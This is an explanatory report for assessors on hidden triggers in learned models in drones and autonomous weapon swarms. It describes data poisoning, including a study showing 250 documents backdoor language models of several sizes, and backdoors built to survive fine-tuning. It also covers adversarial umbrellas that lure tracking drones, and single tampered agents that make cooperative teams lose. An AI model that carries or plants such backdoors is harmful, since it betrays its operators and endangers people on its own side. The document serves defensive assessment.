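# Hidden triggers in coordinated autonomous weapons, and how much control humans keep

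## What a hidden trigger is, and which weapons it could affect

A backdoor is behaviour hidden in a trained machine-learning model that appears only when a particular signal is present. The signal, called the trigger, can be an object, a pattern, a message or a sequence of movements. Without the trigger, the model works about as well as its owner expects, so months of normal use may not reveal the backdoor. Security researchers also call this a Trojan attack.

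Hidden triggers are a military concern because armed forces now put learned models into drones and into the software that directs them. US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A group of such weapons may run copies of a single model. If someone has tampered with that model, every copy has the same fault. In the worst case, the group passes its acceptance tests and then attacks its own side when someone shows it the trigger. Anyone judging whether the group is fit to field needs to know how a backdoor differs from things that only look like one.

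### Two conditions that must hold together

A tampered model has a backdoor if it performs almost normally without the trigger and does what the attacker wants in a large share of cases with it. If f is the untampered model and g is the tampered one, the first condition is that P(g(x) = y) stays close to P(f(x) = y) for an ordinary input x with correct answer y. The second condition is that P(g(T(x)) = t), the attack success rate, is high, where T(x) is the same input with the trigger in it and t is the answer the attacker wants.

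Both conditions are matters of degree. Suppose, with invented figures, that a recognition model correctly labels 96 of every 100 ordinary vehicle images before tampering and 95 afterwards. An accuracy test would show a one-point loss, which ordinary retraining could also cause. Suppose also that the tampered model labels 98 of every 100 images of allied vehicles "hostile" when the trigger is in view. This result should be compared with the untampered model's result on the same images. If the untampered model already labels 5 of them hostile, the tampering accounts for only the other 93.

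Some learned components have no single correct answer to compare against. One example is a coordination policy, the learned rule by which each platform in a group chooses its action from what it senses and is told. Several actions may be reasonable at any moment, so the comparison has to cover whole missions. A policy with a hidden trigger gives near-normal mission results when the trigger is absent and behaves as the attacker chose when it is present.

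The documentation of TrojAI, a set of software tools for research on these attacks, has examples of both sorts. In one, a classifier labels a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when a sticky note is on it. In another, a program that plays the Atari game Boxing fights to win until the trigger appears in the game's data, and from then on it takes punches instead of landing them. In a third, an object detector labels a person as a teddy bear. These examples show that people can build triggers into quite different kinds of model, but they come without measured success rates and don't show how reliably the triggers work outdoors.

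TrojAI adds that the trigger must be rare in normal operation, or it will go off during testing and reveal the attack. A test programme that samples typical conditions is therefore unlikely to include it. TrojAI also says the trigger is most useful when the attacker can produce it at will, though a naturally occurring signal can work if it appears only when the attacker knows what the model should do.

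Poisoning means corrupting the data or feedback a model learns from. It is one way to plant a backdoor, but an attacker can also plant one by altering the finished model directly. Many poisoning attacks don't involve a backdoor and aim only to make a model useless.

### Evasion, hijacking and plain malfunction

An evasion attack fools an untampered model with a specially made input while the model is in use. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this on real consumer drones that follow a person by camera. A learned tracker draws a box around the person in each video frame, and a conventionally programmed distance rule keeps the box at a constant size. A shrinking box normally means that the person is walking away, so the drone flies forward. The researchers printed umbrellas with patterns that made the tracker fix on a small patch of the fabric. The box shrank, and the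 drone closed in on someone who was standing still.

How well this worked depended on what the attacker knew. With full knowledge of the tracking model, Xie and colleagues brought the drone to within half a metre from every starting distance they tried (6 to 12 metres), on both of the models for which they had built their most refined pattern. In those trials, though, a person carried the drone along the ground, for safety and to make measurement easier. The flights with commercial drones are a better guide to practice. In those flights, the researchers did not know the tracking models inside the drones, only one of their umbrellas worked, and each drone made ten flights. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started at 12 metres and came within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, six times. It came within 6 metres three times and never crashed. The smaller DJI Neo crashed in six flights and the HoverAir X1 in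 eight, both from a following distance of about 2 metres. Ten flights is a small sample, so six successes are compatible with a true rate from about 31% to 83%.

Nobody had tampered with these trackers, so securing the training data and the supply chain would not have helped, and searching the model for hidden behaviour would have found nothing planted. A model that withstands every umbrella tested in the laboratory could still contain a backdoor, so the assessor needs separate evidence on backdoors and on resistance to such attacks.

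In the same study, an existing defence that checks whether the tracked box moves as a pedestrian would caught the basic attack in 60.7% of cases on average. After Xie and colleagues redesigned the pattern with that defence in mind, it caught only 2.8%. A second defence, which also checks body pose, still raised the alarm in 52.4% of cases after a similar redesign, but an ordinary umbrella set it off more often, 66.3% of the time. A detection rate measured against an attacker who ignores the detector overstates the protection, and this applies to backdoors too.

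A hijacked data link is a different kind of failure, in which the attacker forges commands or takes over the channel that carries them. The models on board may be working correctly. The umbrella, by contrast, works without external signalling or any wireless connection, according to UC Irvine (2026). Encryption and authentication can help protect a link, but they do little against a backdoor. If the trigger is a message, a legitimate sender can transmit it over a properly authenticated channel without knowing what it will set off.

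An autonomous weapon can also malfunction without an adversary. Its recognition model may fail in fog, or on a vehicle type that was scarce in its training data. Unlike a backdoor's errors, these errors don't follow a signal that someone chose. That difference is clear over hundreds of cases but almost useless for explaining one, because a single drone that turns towards the wrong people looks the same from the ground whatever the cause.

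Investigators with good logs could learn more from them. A forged command would appear in the communications record. Investigators could also replay the recorded inputs through a trusted, untampered copy of the model. If that copy makes the same mistake, evasion or ordinary model weakness is the more likely explanation. If only the suspect copy makes it, tampering becomes more likely. A buyer who received the finished model from a vendor may not have a trusted copy for this comparison.

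### The parts that learn and the parts that do not

A backdoor of this kind requires a learned component. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, divides autonomous warfare into two layers, the individual platform and the orchestration software above it. The orchestration software fuses sensor feeds, assigns tasks and tracks whose drone is where. Either layer can include a learned component.

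On the weapon itself, the obvious place for a hidden trigger is the recognition model, which finds, labels and follows objects in the camera image. This model usually has to run on board because the communications link may fail. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, on drones of the kind already in use in Ukraine, a vision model on a cheap Raspberry Pi computer often judges in a split second whether something is a target, while everything else happens in the cloud.

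The second component that could hold a hidden trigger is the group's coordination policy, if it has a learned one, which many groups do not. In a drone display where each aircraft flies a path fixed in advance, for example, there is no trained rule for an attacker to corrupt. The word "swarm" covers both kinds of group, so an assessor should ask the supplier whether the coordination policy is learned. If it is, one tampered member might also mislead its untampered neighbours, a risk researchers have examined in multi-agent experiments.

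The American plans described below include a language interface, software that would turn a commander's spoken or typed intent into instructions for the fleet. A model used for this could in principle contain a backdoor triggered by a phrase, and the platforms would receive its wrong instruction as a valid order.

These learned parts are surrounded by a lot of conventional code, including the flight controller that keeps the aircraft level, the radio protocol, the limits on where it may fly, and the arming logic. That code may contain malicious instructions too, but ordinary software security covers those, and engineers can read the code line by line. Engineers can't read a learned model this way, because its behaviour is spread over a very large number of numerical weights.

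However, sound conventional code does not stop an earlier error from spreading. In the umbrella experiments, the distance rule worked as its programmers intended, but the tracker gave it a wrong box, so it correctly executed an approach based on that error. A weapon with only a small learned component can still be exposed if that component supplies the one input that everything else depends on.

### What is in service and what is on paper

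The most autonomous drones in regular use still mostly attack targets that a person has chosen. Once a person has selected a target, the Bumblebee drone used in Ukraine can carry out the rest of the attack by itself, including the final strike, according to Transformer. In the United States, Neros Technologies says the guidance on its Archer AI drone "allows the drone to fly itself to an operator-selected target" when communications fail, as Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026) reported. The Pentagon has ordered 14,000 drones from Neros. It plans to buy about 60,000 from all the winning vendors in that round of the competition, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*. That total counts planned purchases, whether or not the drones can finish an attack alone.

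A drone of this type falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon system because a person selects the target, but it is still exposed to backdoors. Between the operator's choice and the impact, an on-board model identifies which pixels are still the target, often when the link is down and nobody can intervene. A trigger that made the tracker switch to something else could send the drone toward a target the operator didn't choose.

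Claims of fuller autonomy need more care. CSIS says that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the platform and that Russia's V2U drone comes closest, but later in the same paper it says Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". These statements are consistent only if "fully autonomous" means something less than end to end, and CSIS gives no test results that would settle the question. It also reports that, in daily practice, hitting one target with one first-person-view drone takes three to six people. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, likewise found that drone autonomy still requires significant pilot involvement. He is a former Army aviation officer who also interviewed Ukrainian and American specialists, so his judgement deserves more weight than a manufacturer's press release.

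Coordination is further behind, at least in what the United States has shown. According to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026), one earlier Navy trial, SWARM, used about a dozen autonomous boats in very simple manoeuvres, and another, LOCUST, relied on choreography.

The challenge in that headline is the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator competition, which the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, opened in January 2026 with two partners. DIU (2026) offered up to $100 million for software that turns voice, text or touch commands into action by a mixed fleet. Different firms may supply different layers of the software. The Decoder reported that OpenAI limits its part to voice control while xAI works across the whole project. In November the Pentagon announced that the program had advanced. The announcement, carried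 in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), describes one operator directing vehicles across several domains but gives no fleet size, error rate or workload figure. ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators have put entries through live testing. The department will publish results when the competition ends, and until then command of a mixed fleet by a single operator remains an aim.

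Much the same is true of Swarm Forge, a separate Pentagon effort. The Pentagon received 133 submissions and chose 25 companies for an event in Florida in June 2026 (Jamison, 2026, *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*). Some were to demonstrate equipment and others only to watch.

The largest plan is the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026. A four-star officer will lead it, and its job is to spread autonomous and robotic systems across the forces. Hegseth also said that realistic exercises and, when possible, combat would show which systems to expand, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Exercises and combat are good tests of whether a drone works in mud and under jamming, but they are unlikely to reveal a trigger that an attacker has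 deliberately kept rare.

A memo of 30 November set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for a commander to be nominated and 1 October 2027 for initial operational capability. Vincent (2026), who obtained the memo, writes in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new combatant command requires authorisation in statute. But National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* argues that the president can create the command under existing law and must then notify Congress, although the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. The October 2027 deadline is for a headquarters to begin its work and does not indicate what a group of drones will be able to do by then.

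None of the demonstrations above involved a backdoor in a weapon. TrojAI's examples are software exercises, and the umbrella study used consumer drones with unaltered models. They leave open whether a tampered model has ever turned up in a weapon in service, and a force that discovered one would have good reason to keep quiet about it. The concern rests on inference rather than on a confirmed incident. Researchers can plant backdoors in recognition models, which weapons have begun to carry, and in learned policies, which weapons may soon carry.

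### An invented group of forty drones

The later calculations use an example group of 40 drones that share one recognition model and one coordination policy. The drones fly at 30 metres a second, and an allied unit is 3 km away. One operator supervises the group and needs 10 seconds to check an engagement. These numbers are invented and don't describe a real system, so conclusions that depend on them would change with different numbers.

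At that speed, a drone that turns towards the allied unit reaches it in 100 seconds, and it flies 300 metres while the operator checks a single engagement. The operator may have the formal right to refuse every attack, but human control means a person's actual ability to understand, direct and stop a use of force. The example does not show whether this operator has that ability.

The group is more autonomous than the drones that Steckler and CSIS describe in everyday use, and closer to what the Orchestrator competition is meant to produce. Its most important feature is that all forty drones run copies of one model. This exposes them to common-cause failure, in which many units fail together because they share one fault. If their faults were unrelated, the group would lose only a few drones at a time. Sending more drones of the same type only adds to the number that can fail together.

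## Tracing where tampering could enter

Many people would handle the example group's recognition model before it reached a drone. Someone collects images and someone else labels them. A contractor starts with a pretrained model, which is a general vision model that another organisation has already trained. The contractor then trains it further on the labelled images, a step called fine-tuning. Technicians may later retrain it on recordings from the field, and software updates replace the model file on every drone. An attacker needs access to only one of these stages, so the assessor has to check all of them.

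Several of the useful records rely on a hash, a short value computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, even slightly, the hash changes. The table shows a plausible arrangement for a military model, though what the buyer can see varies by contract.

| Stage | Who could change something | What the buyer can inspect | Record that would expose a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Sensor crews, data vendors, anyone who can post to a public source | The files, if the contract covers them | Log of sources, with a hash of each file on receipt |
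| Labelling | Annotators and their supervisors, often at a subcontractor | A sample of labels, checked against a second team's work | History of who set or edited each label |
| Pretrained model | Its publisher, the publisher's data suppliers, the site that hosts it | The finished model, rarely its training data | The publisher's signature and hash |
| Contractor training | Engineers with access to the data, code or servers | Code, settings and test results, as far as the contract allows | Training log that ties data and code to the finished model's hash |
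| Fine-tuning | The contractor or the military's own engineers | The added data, and the model before and after | The same log, with the starting model's hash |
| Field retraining | Unit technicians and, indirectly, the opponent | New recordings, if the unit sends them back | List of recordings used and the person who approved the new version |
| Software updates | Whoever builds, signs or loads the update | The update file and its signature | Version and hash on each drone, against the approved ones |

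A second team can catch wrong labels fairly easily, but poisoned images that look right and carry the right label are harder to catch. Hershkovitz (2026) writes in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, that screening tools have difficulty detecting poisoned samples designed to look valid.

The buyer knows least about the history of the pretrained model, which may have learned from hundreds of millions of public images that the buyer never receives. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, cites an earlier estimate that an attacker could poison roughly 40,000 images, or 0.01%, of the public LAION-400M collection of captioned images for about $60. The estimate covers only the cost of getting material into the collection. It doesn't address whether a weapon using a model trained on those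 images would misbehave years later.

Field retraining lets an opponent influence the training data without breaking into a computer. If a unit retrains its model on what its drones filmed last week, the opponent chose some of what they filmed. Whoever labels the recordings, perhaps in a hurry, decides what the model learns from them. This risk is inferred from how retraining works, not from a reported incident.

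Engineers often train a coordination policy in a simulator by scoring its actions over many trial missions, so there may be no labelled dataset to inspect. The assessor would instead need the simulator version, the scoring rule and the training logs.

### What the 250-document study measured

The most informative experiment on how much poisoned data an attacker needs used language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models from scratch on ordinary text mixed with a small number of poisoned documents. The team included researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

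The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Each was trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the larger models were trained on far more clean text. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. For each combination of model size and amount of data, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They trained three models for each setup, 72 in total.

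The hidden behaviour was harmless. The model was supposed to produce gibberish when the trigger phrase appeared and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it during training, without fine-tuning the model first. They used perplexity, which is roughly how improbable each successive piece of text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger already meant the text was visibly damaged.

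With 250 documents or more, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

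Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. At the average length of the poisoned documents in this study, that would mean about 7,000 documents for the smallest model and about 155,000 for the largest, so a buyer could make an attack harder by adding clean data. If the attacker instead needs a fixed number of documents, such as 250, one person could write them all, and adding clean data gives no protection because the necessary share shrinks as the dataset grows.

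Adding clean data makes poisoned documents harder to find. If 250 of 10 million documents are poisoned, inspectors who read 10,000 at random have about a 22% chance of picking at least one. If 250 of 100 million are poisoned, the chance is about 2.5%. The inspectors would still have to recognise a poisoned document when they read it.

The study doesn't show that 250 images could turn a drone against its own side. Gibberish is a general collapse of the output, whereas a useful backdoor in a recognition model would have to change one particular judgement, at different distances and angles and in different light, while leaving the rest of the model's recognition intact. Anthropic says in its own account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours, and that earlier research found behaviours such as bypassing a model's safety rules harder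 to plant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also notes that the result does not prove that 250 documents could install a complex data-stealing behaviour in a leading model.

The proportions may differ too. In a hypothetical set of 20,000 labelled vehicle images, 250 poisoned images would be 1.25% of the total, thousands of times the share in the largest language model's training data. An experiment on text can't establish how many poisoned images an attack would need. A coordination policy that learns from simulated missions may not be trained on documents at all, in which case an attacker would have to interfere with the simulator, the scoring rule or the training runs.

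The study is most relevant to the language interface that turns a commander's words into instructions. Even there, ExecutiveGov overstates the result by saying it holds for a language model "of any size", since the largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters. In a second set of experiments, closer to what a contractor would do, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial OpenAI model, to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for an attack success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. Switching languages is still a simple behaviour, but a contractor's employee could easily slip a few dozen examples into a fine-tuning set.

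### Whether later training removes a backdoor

A buyer can sometimes overwrite a backdoor hidden in an outside model by fine-tuning it on clean data. In one test, Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning and then continued with clean ones. After about 100,000 clean examples, the attack success rate was close to zero. In another test, on a model still in its general training, clean text weakened the backdoor only slowly.

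Examples that directly contradicted the hidden behaviour worked much faster. About 100 of them cut the attack success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and a similar treatment brought the rate in a smaller open model almost to zero. But the researchers could write these examples because they knew what the hidden behaviour was, which a buyer wouldn't know. Souly and colleagues also say that they have not demonstrated a complete attack, because they did not show a backdoor surviving the realistic further training that a commercial model receives.

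Other researchers have since built backdoors designed to survive further fine-tuning. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) compares a new method with older ones after fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. Persistence fell below 30% for two older methods, often to zero in the larger models, but stayed at 99–100% for the new one. A third older method also persisted almost completely, but its attack success rate was much lower, so high persistence alone does not make an attack effective.

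*MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports a result between these extremes. Fine-tuning on an unrelated task cut the attack success rate to about 40%, which is still far too high for a weapon. The model's accuracy on its new task was 91.55%, against 91.68% for a model that had started clean, so the difference would have given its owner no reason to suspect tampering.

The closest published evidence on drones comes from research on robots. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) tests models that take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. The attacker tampered with the model before its release and had no access to the buyer's data or training. After the buyer fine-tuned the model on clean data, the attack success rate averaged 95.3% in one simulator and 91.7% in another. On real robots it was 79.8%. An earlier method's success rate under the same conditions was between 31.7%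 and 39.4%. The tampered models scored 95.0% on ordinary tasks, compared with 96.4% for standard models.

The drop from simulation to real robots suggests that simulator results somewhat overestimate the attacker's success. Still, four successes in five is a high rate for a backdoor that has been through the buyer's own training. These were robot tasks, and the attack might succeed more or less often on a drone that films moving vehicles from several hundred metres up.

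Fine-tuning can activate a backdoor. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes backdoors in pretrained vision models that stay dormant until the buyer fine-tunes the model. A test on delivery could miss such a backdoor because the model would not yet misbehave. An assessor should therefore test each fine-tuned version as a new model and not count fine-tuning as a safeguard.

### How closed a military pipeline is

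Armed forces can guard against some tampering by keeping training data on classified networks, vetting the people who handle it, and photographing vehicles themselves instead of collecting pictures from the web. Someone who can only publish web pages can't get material into such a dataset. Anthropic says that, for attackers in general, the main difficulty was already getting their material into a training set, not producing enough of it.

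Recruiting an insider would get round that difficulty. Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) that a compromised engineer would give the greatest chance of success but is also the hardest and riskiest route. Conti wants the United States to poison its adversaries' models, a proposal whose legality is debated, so he has an interest in presenting the technique as effective. This makes his judgement about the difficulty more credible.

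However, few pipelines are closed from the first image onward. A force can photograph its own vehicles freely, but it will have far fewer labelled images of an opponent's newest vehicle, especially in snow or under camouflage netting. That shortage is a reason to start from a model someone else trained on public images and to buy more images from commercial suppliers. Conti writes that the United States relies on open-source, commercial or foreign-derived datasets, though he gives no figures for weapons. Hershkovitz argues that a poisoner need not breach a classified system if it is enough to leave corrupted material where future systems are likely to collect it.

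Pentagon policy also favours outside components. DoW's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September 2026, directs the department's organisations to prioritise existing, open-source and commercial software over developing their own. (DoW is the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) There are good reasons for this, including speed and cost, but it means vetted staff in a secure building may be working on a model whose early history nobody there knows.

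Scarce data has an advantage for the defender because a team can look at every image in a set of 20,000, which is hardly feasible for 400 million. The team can also expect to find out where each image came from.

Secrecy therefore protects the later stages better than the early ones. A stranger who poisons public images can't choose which weapon they will affect, and can't observe the training that the backdoor must survive. The publisher of a pretrained model, or an employee of the contractor, faces fewer obstacles. An assessor with limited time should begin with the outside model and the people who can edit the contractor's training data. The outside model's origin would matter much less if fine-tuning reliably removed backdoors, but the robot experiments give little reason to assume that it does.

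### What the records can prove

The September 2026 instruction requires many of the records an assessor would want. All software on the department's networks must have machine-readable evidence of its components, the integrity of its build process and its security. The evidence includes a software bill of materials, an inventory of components that must cover outside components and their dependencies, and provenance, a verifiable history of where the software came from and how its makers built it. Cryptographic attestations add a chain of custody. For outside components, officials must also consider whether the source is trustworthy, whether its releases are signed, and whether a foreign adversary could own, fund or control the project.

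The requirements are less clear for models. Software teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets "used to generate or test software". This requirement is in a part of the instruction about AI in software development, and it plainly covers coding assistants. It does not mention the training data for a recognition model that is itself the product. A buyer who wants a record of that data should require it in the contract rather than rely on the instruction.

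The instruction also exempts software developed with research and prototype funding until it moves into acquisition or operational use. A drone's recognition model may well begin as a prototype. If its developers kept no record of the training data, applying the rule years later can't recreate it. Hershkovitz recommends provenance and integrity controls early in the creation of datasets and models, not only at deployment. According to ExecutiveGov, 2025 guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also includes checking provenance during data collection.

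Two further requirements help more with ordinary faults than with backdoors. Each AI-enabled capability must meet performance benchmarks before deployment, and its users must keep monitoring those benchmarks afterwards, but a model with a backdoor can pass both checks. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reported that a person must also review and approve AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functions. Such a review works for code but not for a model's weights.

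Even complete records can miss tampering. A valid signature shows that the file has not changed since a particular organisation signed it. If someone poisoned the model before that, the signature will still be valid. An inventory lists the name and version of a pretrained model, but not what the model does when a trigger appears. A provenance record may correctly state that 250 images came from an approved supplier without showing that one of the supplier's employees altered them first.

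The buyer could also retrain the model from the recorded data and compare the result with the delivered file. Training involves chance, which is why Souly and colleagues repeated each of their combinations three times. Two runs without tampering will usually produce different files, so a mismatch would not prove tampering. Nor would matching behaviour prove the model clean, because the same poisoned data could produce the same backdoor both times.

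Records are most useful after someone has found a problem. If investigators learn that a supplier's images were poisoned, they can use the records to trace which models were trained on those images and which drones carry those models, and take the drones out of use the same day. Without the records, they would have to suspect every model the contractor had delivered.

In the example group, checking hashes would quickly pick out a single drone with an altered model. If all forty match the approved version, the operator knows nobody has replaced the model since it was approved, though it may already have contained a backdoor at that point.

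## Judging what one compromised platform could do to the group

Suppose that, after the last hash check, a technician replaces the coordination policy on one of the example group's forty drones with a backdoored version. The other thirty-nine still carry the approved policy. The damage depends on how much they rely on what the compromised drone does and reports. Some reliance is deliberate, because drones that ignored one another would gain little from flying as a group.

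### How a group learns to act together

In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several platforms, which researchers call agents, train together for one shared reward. Each agent acts on a partial view, made up of its own current sensor readings and a memory of earlier ones.

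Much of this research uses the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a test environment built on a strategy game. Each agent controls one soldier in a small battle against a computer-controlled enemy. The team earns reward for wounding enemies, 10 for each one killed and 200 for winning. No soldier has a score of its own, so the training method has to work out how much each soldier's action contributed. One method, VDN, treats the team's prospects as a sum:

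Q_total = Q_1 + Q_2 + … + Q_n

Here Q_i is agent i's contribution to the team's expected future reward if it takes a given action, estimated from what the agent has seen so far. If the sum is a good approximation, the agents can maximize the team's total without communicating, because each can simply pick the action with its highest Q_i. A second method, QMIX, allows more complicated combinations, as long as raising one agent's Q_i never lowers the total. A third, MAPPO, trains a separate network to evaluate the whole team's situation and uses those evaluations to improve each agent's policy. All three methods can use information from the whole battlefield during training, but a deployed agent has only its own view.

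The estimates are reliable only while teammates behave as they did in training. If advancing worked in training because a neighbour always covered an agent's flank, the agent may keep advancing after the neighbour stops covering it. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) makes the general point that coordination depends on every teammate carrying out its assigned action.

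### How one fault reaches the others

The simplest way for a compromised drone to disrupt the group is physical interference. It can fly into its neighbours' paths, block their view or collide with them. Even neighbours with no learned components would have to swerve. The effect is mostly local, since one drone can obstruct only those near it.

False messages can travel much further. If the drones share target reports, a tampered drone can report an allied vehicle as hostile over a properly authenticated link. In the example group, the thirty-nine untampered drones might then head for the allied unit while the tampered one stays where it is. That depends on whether a drone will attack on another's report without confirmation from its own camera. An assessor can often find this out by reading the conventional code that combines the reports.

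Published work on false information mostly concerns disruption. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes evasion attacks that make agents see the same battle differently. SMAC teams often win by focusing fire on the weakest enemy, which fails if the agents disagree about which enemy that is. An attacker who wants a group to strike an ally must instead make all the drones agree on the same wrong target, and evidence that disagreement is easy to cause doesn't show that this is easy too.

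A compromised platform can affect the group without contact or messages because the other agents have learned to rely on its behavior. They see it move and respond as they were trained to, although the movement no longer means what it used to mean. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a method for catching backdoors at run time, describes this as a way for one poisoned agent to compromise a whole cooperative team.

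A backdoor in a shared model is already in every drone, so it doesn't have to spread. Each drone responds separately when it detects the trigger. In a group of forty, a painted object might set off the five drones that can see it, while a broadcast message could set off all forty. Isolating one misbehaving drone would stop a fault that spreads from it, but would leave the same backdoor in the other thirty-nine.

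In the example group, all forty drones receive the same file, so an attacker who tampers with it before approval reaches every drone with the same effort as one. Much of the research on single-agent backdoors instead assumes that poisoning every agent takes a lot of effort and is easy to notice, which is reasonable when each agent has a separately trained policy. A single compromised platform is more likely where someone swaps a file after approval, where one unit retrains its own drone, or where an ally or another manufacturer contributes vehicles with their own models. The mixed fleets that the Pentagon wants one operator to command would fit the last case.

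### One tampered soldier in a team of eight

*A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested whether one tampered agent could defeat its own team. Yu, Yan and Liu used the SMAC map with eight marines on each side, retraining one marine's policy and leaving the other seven unchanged. The trigger was a sequence of movements by a nearby enemy soldier, and the hidden behaviour lasted for 20 time steps afterwards.

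The study assumes an attacker who either belongs to the team and retrains one agent, or works for the outside firm that trains the models. Either attacker can alter some of the training observations and rewards but not the network's structure. In the experiment, the tampered marine also trained alongside the exact policies its teammates would use in the test. This is much more access than an enemy watching from outside would have, though a training contractor could have it.

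Yu and colleagues report an attack success of 91.6% for teams trained with VDN and 90.7% for QMIX. They calculate it as the relative fall in the win rate:

attack success = (W_clean − W_triggered) / W_clean

W_clean is the win rate of an untampered team without the trigger, and W_triggered is the win rate of the tampered team with it. The untampered VDN team won 95.6% of its battles, so 91.6% means the tampered team won about 8% of its battles with the trigger present. The usual attack success rate, which is the share of triggered battles that the tampered team fails to win, would be about 92%, but an untampered team also fails to win 4.4% of the time.

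The 3.7% variation in clean performance is a relative change too. Without the trigger, the tampered VDN team still won about 92% of its battles. The QMIX team's variation was 3.9%, so it still won about 93%.

In the battle the researchers examined most closely, the tampered marine walked away from the fight but stayed where its teammates could see it. Two of them moved to worse positions or stopped shooting. The team stopped concentrating its fire, and the enemy killed the other seven marines and then the tampered one. In a comparable battle without the trigger, four marines survived. VDN and QMIX agents act on their own observations, so this is evidence that agents learn to rely on their teammates, but it provides little evidence about the effects of false messages.

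It is unclear how much of the damage came from misled teammates, because the study has no comparison team in which one marine stands idle or leaves. In an even battle, being one marine short might be enough to lose. A version of the backdoor without special training to mislead teammates still cut the win rate by 79.1% with VDN and 69.0% with QMIX. Most of the harm may therefore have come from one marine working against its side, with the misled teammates adding to it.

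### What BLAST added

The same research group extended the experiment a year later in *BLAST* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), using SMAC teams of three, five and eight and adding MAPPO to the training methods. The attacker had the same access as before. The table gives the tampered team's win rate without and with the trigger.

| Team, with one tampered agent | VDN | QMIX | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
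| 3 agents | 95.5% → 0% | 95.2% → 0% | 94.1% → 13.2% |
| 5 agents | 93.6% → 4.3% | 92.8% → 1.9% | 90.8% → 16.7% |
| 8 agents | 93.7% → 3.1% | 93.5% → 4.6% | 91.6% → 18.4% |

By the same relative measure as in 2024, attack success ranged from 81.1% to 100%. MAPPO teams resisted the attack somewhat better on all three maps but still lost most of their battles, so the choice of training method may reduce the harm without making a team safe. MAPPO teams also lost more of their performance when the trigger was absent. With eight agents, their win rate fell from 97.5% to 91.6%, a drop that a tester could detect in a few hundred battles by comparing the team with an untampered one.

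Fang and colleagues base their main figure for clean variation on reward, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2024 figure, which used win rates. They also report win rates separately, and those can be compared. Without the trigger, the eight-agent team's win rate fell by 2.0% with VDN and 3.4% with QMIX, both smaller losses than in 2024. The newer backdoor was slightly better hidden as well as more damaging.

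Win rates alone exaggerate the damage. With the trigger present, the eight-agent VDN team won 96.7% fewer battles than an untampered team but earned only 48.6% less reward, because it still hurt the enemy a good deal before losing. Win rate may be the right measure for a force that needs every target destroyed, but reward is more informative for one that only wants to delay an opponent.

The reward figures also provide weak evidence about team size. In the three-agent VDN team, where the tampered agent was a third of the force, reward fell by 86.1%. It fell by 49.4% with five agents and 48.6% with eight. The smaller loss with five agents than with three fits the idea that a larger team dilutes one member's influence, but the loss barely shrank further with eight. The maps also differed, and the hidden behaviour lasted twice as long in the five-agent battles. These three results are not a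 reliable basis for estimating the effect on the example group, where one drone is 2.5% of the force.

In a second environment, Pursuit, eight agents tried to surround ten moving targets. The tampered agent's teammates earned less reward while the hidden behaviour lasted, and most didn't recover quickly after it ended because they were out of position. The Pursuit results are graphs without an attack success figure, but they suggest that stopping a tampered drone might not restore its group at once.

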